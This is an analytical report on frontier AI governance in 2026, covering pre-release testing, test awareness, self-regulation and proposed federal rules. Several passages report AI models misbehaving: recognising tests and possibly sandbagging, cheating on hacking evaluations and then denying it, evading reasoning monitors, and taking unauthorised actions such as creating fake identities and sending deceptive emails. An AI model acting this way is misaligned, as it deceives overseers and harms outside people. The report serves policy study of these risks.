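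The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so these results measure what an attacker could do after defeating those safeguards or stealing the weights, not what an ordinary customer can do.

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes this as the company's own choice. The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop a release without being ordered to. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, so it gave up less than it would have by abandoning its only leading model.

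The best-documented review of GPT-6.2 Astra came from SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. The group reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) that it received the model on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. With the outside classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of these requests, and it released the model 11 days later. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably have been protected anyway, but the test led OpenAI to restore a layer of protection that would matter if the classifiers failed.

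During these reviews, the administration began to seek firmer arrangements. In late September the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal tests, an outside audit and a review by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

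On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to make recommendations. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", as MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported. The task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Eight days later, its head, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

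### What a test can establish when the model suspects it

Reviews before release rely on a model acting in tests much as it does in use, an assumption that is getting weaker as models increasingly recognise tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's system card, which found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

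Suppose, for example, that a model never breaks its instructions when it recognises a test, but does so in 5% of other situations. Researchers run 1,000 tests and the model recognises 900. It breaks its instructions in five of the other 100, so the researchers record a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure. If the next version recognises 980 tests and behaves no better in real use, they will see one failure and may conclude that the model has become five times safer.

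Researchers could correct for this by counting only the tests that the model failed to recognise, but these are hard to identify because a model's output does not always show whether it suspected a test. Anthropic accepts that its measures of this awareness are imperfect.

The problem affects some kinds of evidence more than others. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the situation. A failure is less informative, because the model may have held back. Anthropic's report discusses this behaviour, known as sandbagging, which a model might do on a person's instructions or by its own choice. Tests of separate classifiers are also fairly robust, since a classifier judges text without relying on the main model's cooperation. The weakest evidence is good behaviour in a test of how a model acts unsupervised.

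Reviewers need to check even apparent successes, because a model may have cheated. UK AISI ran five leading models through 475 hacking tests each, and all five tried to cheat, for example by looking up answers online or probing the test software. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models admitted cheating less than half the time when asked. Cheating can raise a model's score and sandbagging lowers it, so reviewers cannot assume that scores err in one direction. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures, because its monitor may have missed some cases.

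More realistic tests should be harder for models to recognise, and Anthropic now bases some of its scenarios on records of real internal work. But realistic tests can be dangerous. In July, UK AISI gave models internet access with their hacking classifiers turned off. Nolan reported that Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. A sealed environment would have prevented them, but might also have made the test easier for the models to recognise.

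Developers and governments therefore also need evidence from real use, where monitors (often other AI models) watch what a system does and read its written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI report published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used tests before release to track the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour. They found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra similarly reports that the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Reviewers who cannot trust a model's good behaviour in tests may have to rely on monitoring that is also becoming less dependable.

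## Arguments for voluntary commitments and for binding rules

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking Congress for binding rules on frontier models, after years of governing their releases mainly by their own promises. They disagreed on whether the government should be able to stop a release, which researchers had been debating since at least 2023. A study of the American chemical industry offers evidence on what happens when companies regulate themselves without penalties.

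### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. The White House obtained its first commitments four months after GPT-4 came out, and more than three years later Congress had passed no law on frontier models. But regulators can act quickly under existing laws. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT ten days after a data breach, using privacy rules older than the product. Companies can also drop their promises quickly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

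Developers invent many of the methods for making their models safer. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that developers are best placed to improve safety practices and that regulators lack expertise and information. They still reject relying on self-regulation, because market pressure leads developers to spend too little on safety and because democratic governments should have a say in such an important technology. This seems right, since knowing how to reduce a risk doesn't entitle a company to decide how much of it other people must bear.

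The tests are also immature, and a law that names a particular test may keep developers running it after it has stopped being useful. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that acting too early could lock in poor requirements, and that heavy burdens could slow safety research. The concern about poor requirements has grown since then, because models now often recognise when they are being tested. But bad tests weaken the case for releasing a model as much as the case for regulating it. Somebody has to decide what to do when a result is inconclusive, and a law can require the developer to defend its decision to an outsider without specifying which test to use.

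Regulation might also serve the largest companies. Officials who depend on developers for expertise may come to share their views, which economists call regulatory capture, and large firms can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. To reduce these risks, Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting periods before officials can work for companies they regulated, staff rotation between roles, consultation with many interest groups, and subsidies for smaller developers. Voluntary arrangements are no safer from capture, since each developer writes its own standard. The White House, for example, agreed on an unpublished review process with a handful of large companies without a binding law.

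The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer, because a national rule can't bind a rival that stays out of the country. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model, from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the leading closed models. If a law kept every American model off the market for an extra 30 days, that lead would shrink by about a third, to 63 days. This would happen only once if developers kept working on their next model during each review. A law that stopped development for 30 days before every new model would shorten the lead by another month each time. Competition is therefore a much better argument against pauses in development than against a short review before release. Competition also undermines voluntary restraint, since Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason for dropping its promise.

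### A race between two firms

An example shows why a developer might release a model too early even if it would prefer everyone to be careful. Two firms have each finished a model, and each must choose between testing it further and releasing it immediately. The numbers are the profits each firm expects.

| | Firm B tests longer | Firm B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests longer | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
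| Firm A releases early | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If firm B tests longer, firm A gets a payoff of 8 by releasing early and 6 by also testing longer. If B releases early, A gets 4 by doing the same and 2 by testing longer. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had tested longer. A promise to test longer doesn't change these payoffs, so each firm still gains by breaking it.

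A penalty makes testing the better choice once the expected penalty exceeds 2. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the firm has to pay it. If it is 3, for instance, early release earns 5 against a careful rival and 1 against a hasty one, while testing earns 6 and 2. If a regulator catches one early release in ten, the penalty must be more than 20. If audits raise the chance to one in two, a penalty above 4 is enough.

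If each point represents $10 million, early release gains a firm $20 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter the firm, even if the state caught every offender. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, which would be large enough.

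Some of what the example leaves out favours voluntary commitments. Real firms release one model after another. If each firm permanently stops cooperating once the other cheats, a firm that cheats gains 2 now but loses 2 at every later release. Cooperating is then the better choice for any firm that values each release more than half as much as the one before it. Customers may also avoid a company with a reputation for carelessness. But both mechanisms require people to see how carefully a firm tested, and cooperation becomes harder as more firms compete.

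The example also assumes that longer testing finds something useful and that a regulator punishes only the guilty. If officials fined careful firms as often as careless ones, the fines would not deter carelessness. A foreign firm might ignore the penalty. The table includes only the firms' profits, although the people with the most to lose from a dangerous release may not be customers of either firm.

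### Harm to outsiders, private information and equal treatment

Even a developer with no competitors could test too little, because it receives the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the damage. Lawsuits only partly correct this because, as Schuett and colleagues point out, the costs could exceed what a developer is able to pay. For example, a company worth $10 billion could lose at most $10 billion from a disaster that cost $100 billion.

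Delay can also harm people outside the company. When Fable 5 went offline, hospitals and security teams lost a tool they were using, and some people who might benefit from a new model are not its developer's customers. These harms are a good reason to set deadlines for reviews and to count a model's benefits when deciding on its release, but they do little to justify letting the company that earns the revenue weigh those benefits against the risks.

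Private information makes the problem worse, because developers know which tests they ran and which results worried them, while customers, rivals and officials mostly know what developers choose to publish. A law can require disclosure without giving anyone power over the release, and many opponents of licensing would require nothing more. But somebody has to be able to check the disclosures. Detailed reports can also reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators collect only what they need and show it to few people.

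Voluntary commitments place the greatest burden on the companies that take them seriously. Companies' scores on the White House commitments varied widely, and a low score carried no penalty. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have retreated from their own commitments or worked around them, and that no outside standard existed to stop them. A binding rule would at least put careful and careless companies under the same obligation.

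Equal treatment is also an argument for limiting the government. The export order against Fable 5 applied to one company, and the limited release of GPT-5.6 followed a private request to another. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. The cases on public record may not support "regularly," but the complaint about criteria is fair. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, concluded that the export order strengthened the case for an Act of Congress. Officials can also apply a statute unfairly, but a company can then compare its treatment with the text and go to court.

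### The chemical industry's experiment

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association for chemical companies, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% in ten years, partly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. One code required members to keep reducing waste and emissions but didn't set an amount. Members graded their own progress in an annual report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

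King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American law had required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals since 1987, so they could compare members with non-members. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

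Companies were more likely to be members if they were dirtier, larger or better known. King and Lenox had expected dirtier companies to join, because a company with a poor record gains most from belonging to a respectable programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. A second method, which in effect tested whether companies changed after joining or leaving, showed no significant effect in either direction. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, but the results do not establish that it made them worse.

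Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could truthfully have claimed great progress during its programme. But after 1990 members kept improving at about the same rate as before, while the rest of the industry improved faster than it had. Responsible Care may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it. However, the study's models explained little of the variation in improvement, members may have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, and toxic releases were only one of the programme's concerns.

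King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that other researchers credit with making American nuclear plants safer. The institute had fewer members, they faced less economic competition, and it had the backing of a government regulator. It twice shared its own assessments with that regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties applied by "informed outsiders", such as a public agency or independent certifiers.

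The chemical industry later moved in that direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later said that successful programmes have outside pressure, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules.

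Developers' safety frameworks closely resemble the original Responsible Care codes. Each company sets its own targets and mostly judges its own progress. There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. But King and Lenox could discover that the programme wasn't working only because a law already required every company to publish comparable figures. Nobody has such figures for AI, so researchers can grade the companies' documents but can't yet measure whether signing a commitment made a developer's models less dangerous.

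### Principles, licences and company-wide rules

Supporters of binding rules still have to decide how detailed to make them. Schuett and colleagues distinguish principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, from specific rules, such as a duty to test them by a named protocol. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to meet the wording of a rule rather than its purpose. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves.

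Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information, that regulators can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions has more reason to prefer detailed rules. The advice is also sound only if regulators can watch developers closely, because without a capable regulator, a duty to be safe leaves a developer about as free as a voluntary commitment does. CAISI and the EU AI Office are both short of staff or money for this task.

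Anderljung and colleagues consider a stricter option, in which a developer needs a licence to release a frontier model widely and perhaps to develop one. The conditions could depend on what tests find:

- If a severe risk is extremely unlikely, the developer can release the model without special restrictions.
- If the tests are inconclusive, it can limit who receives the weights and watch for new dangers, perhaps for a year.
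- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, it can vet users and block the dangerous uses.
- If it can't control a severe risk, it must not release the model and should consider deleting it.

A licence could therefore require staged release rather than only permit or forbid a launch. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 and justified only for activities that might cause large-scale harm. The paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all of them endorsed every claim. In hacking tests in 2026, some models came much closer to posing a risk of large-scale harm. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted better standards and more expert regulators before strict enforcement, but progress on both has been slower.

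Licences and many disclosure laws must define the models they cover, usually by training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead. Shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. It had learned to reason at length before answering, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing power this takes during use. Lawyers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. Defining models by their dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

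Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare developers to banks, which regulators supervise as whole institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to compare AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs. The bank comparison is better for a hosted model, because the developer can weaken the filters or lose the weights at any time. Published weights are more like a drug already on sale, except that anyone can alter them.

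A spending threshold spares start-ups and is simple to apply, but it would miss a small company that cheaply turned someone else's open-weight model into a good hacking tool. Anthropic's proposal and the FRONTIER Act both include spending thresholds, and Anthropic's also requires a minimum amount of training compute. Requiring both covers fewer companies than either test alone, so it still misses cheap but dangerous models.

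An industry body with legal powers would be a compromise between voluntary commitments and binding rules. The Cato Institute points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American securities firms. An analysis in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a similar body for AI. All frontier developers would have to obey its rules, and a company could appeal first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The largest members could write the rules to suit themselves, but Lawfare argues that careful design of the body's governance and supervision can limit this danger. The chemical industry's experience supports requiring a supervisor with real powers.

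### What developers and governments propose

In June 2026 the two leading American developers each published a plan for a federal law. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), and OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on the day President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews.

| | Anthropic's plan | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development | Mainly developers of the most capable models, with no figure |
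| Outside review | Independent evaluators examine the models and the company's risk report | CAISI tests the most capable models before public release, and auditors check compliance every year |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, in specified circumstances | No |
| State laws on the same risks | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strict as the plan | Give way to the federal law |

Anthropic suggests several ways to design an agency's power to block releases. The agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, if the developer's evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer had corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One suggested safeguard would require the agency to ask a court for these remedies,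 with temporary orders in emergencies. Another would require it to treat equally capable models alike. The Fable 5 dispute gives developers a reason to want both safeguards.

Another of the plan's suggested safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If government testers found a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the agency could not use this power, though that might be when it needed it most. Anthropic later turned the plan into a draft bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported in October that the bill would let the government block a model that imminently threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That standard sounds narrower than the June plan's "significant risk", and such a threat would be hard to prove before a release.

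OpenAI's plan would make CAISI's tests compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The deadline is reasonable protection against an underfunded agency, but it also gives companies less reason to want the agency well funded. Two days after OpenAI published the plan, its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged lawmakers to fund testing and reject approval requirements, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

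OpenAI has since called for stricter rules. In September it asked Congress for mandatory rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). This would go beyond the June plan if a model could fail at such a gate. In November its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for ways to restrict or shut down potentially dangerous systems (Jolyen, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, questioned this support for strict standards because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047.

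Political donations give critics another reason to doubt OpenAI's support for regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that the group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI said the donation was personal, and the group says it wants a strong national framework. Legislators can still fairly ask OpenAI which bill it would accept.

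Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules and cited their own recent decisions to pause testing or releases. Those pauses are good evidence that companies sometimes stop voluntarily, but they don't show that a company would stop when a rival was about to overtake it, as in the two-firm example.

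The same day, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An agreement that included China would address the argument from foreign competition better than any national law could. But principles agreed between governments bind developers only when each country writes them into its law. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill.

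Some American campaigners want to go much further. On 12 November, as Claims Journal reported, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity as evidence against the companies. Suing lets the campaigners act without waiting for Congress, but a judge would have to settle a disputed technical question using a law written for other purposes. An order would also bind only the defendants. Foreign developers would carry on, so the argument that restrictions help foreign competitors applies fully here.

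### Rules that begin before release

Release is a convenient point to apply a law because it is public and easy to date. But several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing, including the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A rule that applied only on release would not have covered that attack. California sued OpenAI in November, citing the July attack and alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable.

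Anderljung and colleagues gave several reasons in 2023 for regulating development as well as release. Thieves can steal a model before its launch, staff may use it widely inside the company, and a developer may never intend to sell it. They point out that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and that laboratories must register to hold certain dangerous germs and toxins. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the example of a developer that privately uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. They also describe a company with two models, one able to act independently and the other trained on dangerous biological data, that are much riskier together than apart. A review of each product at launch could miss that danger.

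The developers' plans only partly cover internal use. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, and OpenAI wants periodic outside assessments of highly capable internal models. Six months is a long time between reports, given that Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for only six weeks before the company announced it. Both plans also define incidents in ways that would probably have excluded the July attack. OpenAI's covers incidents with deployed models, and Anthropic's keeps California's narrow definitions of loss of control and deception.

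OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed an earlier trigger. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A developer can measure this during training, before anybody uses the model for real work. But average prediction error only roughly indicates whether a model has particular dangerous abilities, and Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date. Each company would also have an incentive to cross a limit before its competitors, so the agreement would need outside checks and a penalty for breaking it.

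Requiring approval for every internal version would be impractical, because developers produce many experimental models and need to study dangerous ones to make them safer. A law could instead extend staged release to the period before launch by setting conditions for the riskiest steps, such as connecting a model to the internet, letting it run without supervision or giving it to the whole staff. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it held a 24-hour review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview.

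Rules on internal use matter even if the only concern is public release, because testing a model's most dangerous abilities often means switching off its safeguards and giving it realistic tools. During UK AISI's own tests in July, models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. A law that requires more testing before release will lead to more of these experiments, so it also needs to specify how developers and government testers must contain them.
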